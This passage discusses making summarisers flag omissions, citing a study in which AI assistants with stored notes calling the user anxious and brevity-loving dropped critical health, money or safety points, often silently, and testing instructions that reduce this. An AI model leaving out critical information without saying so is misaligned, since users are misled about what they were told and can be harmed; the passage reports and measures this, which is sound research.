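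A summariser could make omissions easier to notice by mentioning them. Cahyono (2026), in *Remembered as Brief*, tested a similar idea with AI assistants answering everyday questions about health, money and safety. The assistants had stored notes describing the user as anxious and fond of short answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite left out at least one critical point in 68% of answers, and in 54% it did so without telling the user. A one-line instruction to keep critical information and mention any omissions reduced unmentioned omissions to 5%, but 58% of answers still left out a critical point. Most users would then know that something was missing but would still have to find it.

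Listing the essential points before writing the answer restored more of the missing content for four of the five assistants. However, the assistants were answering questions, not summarising documents.
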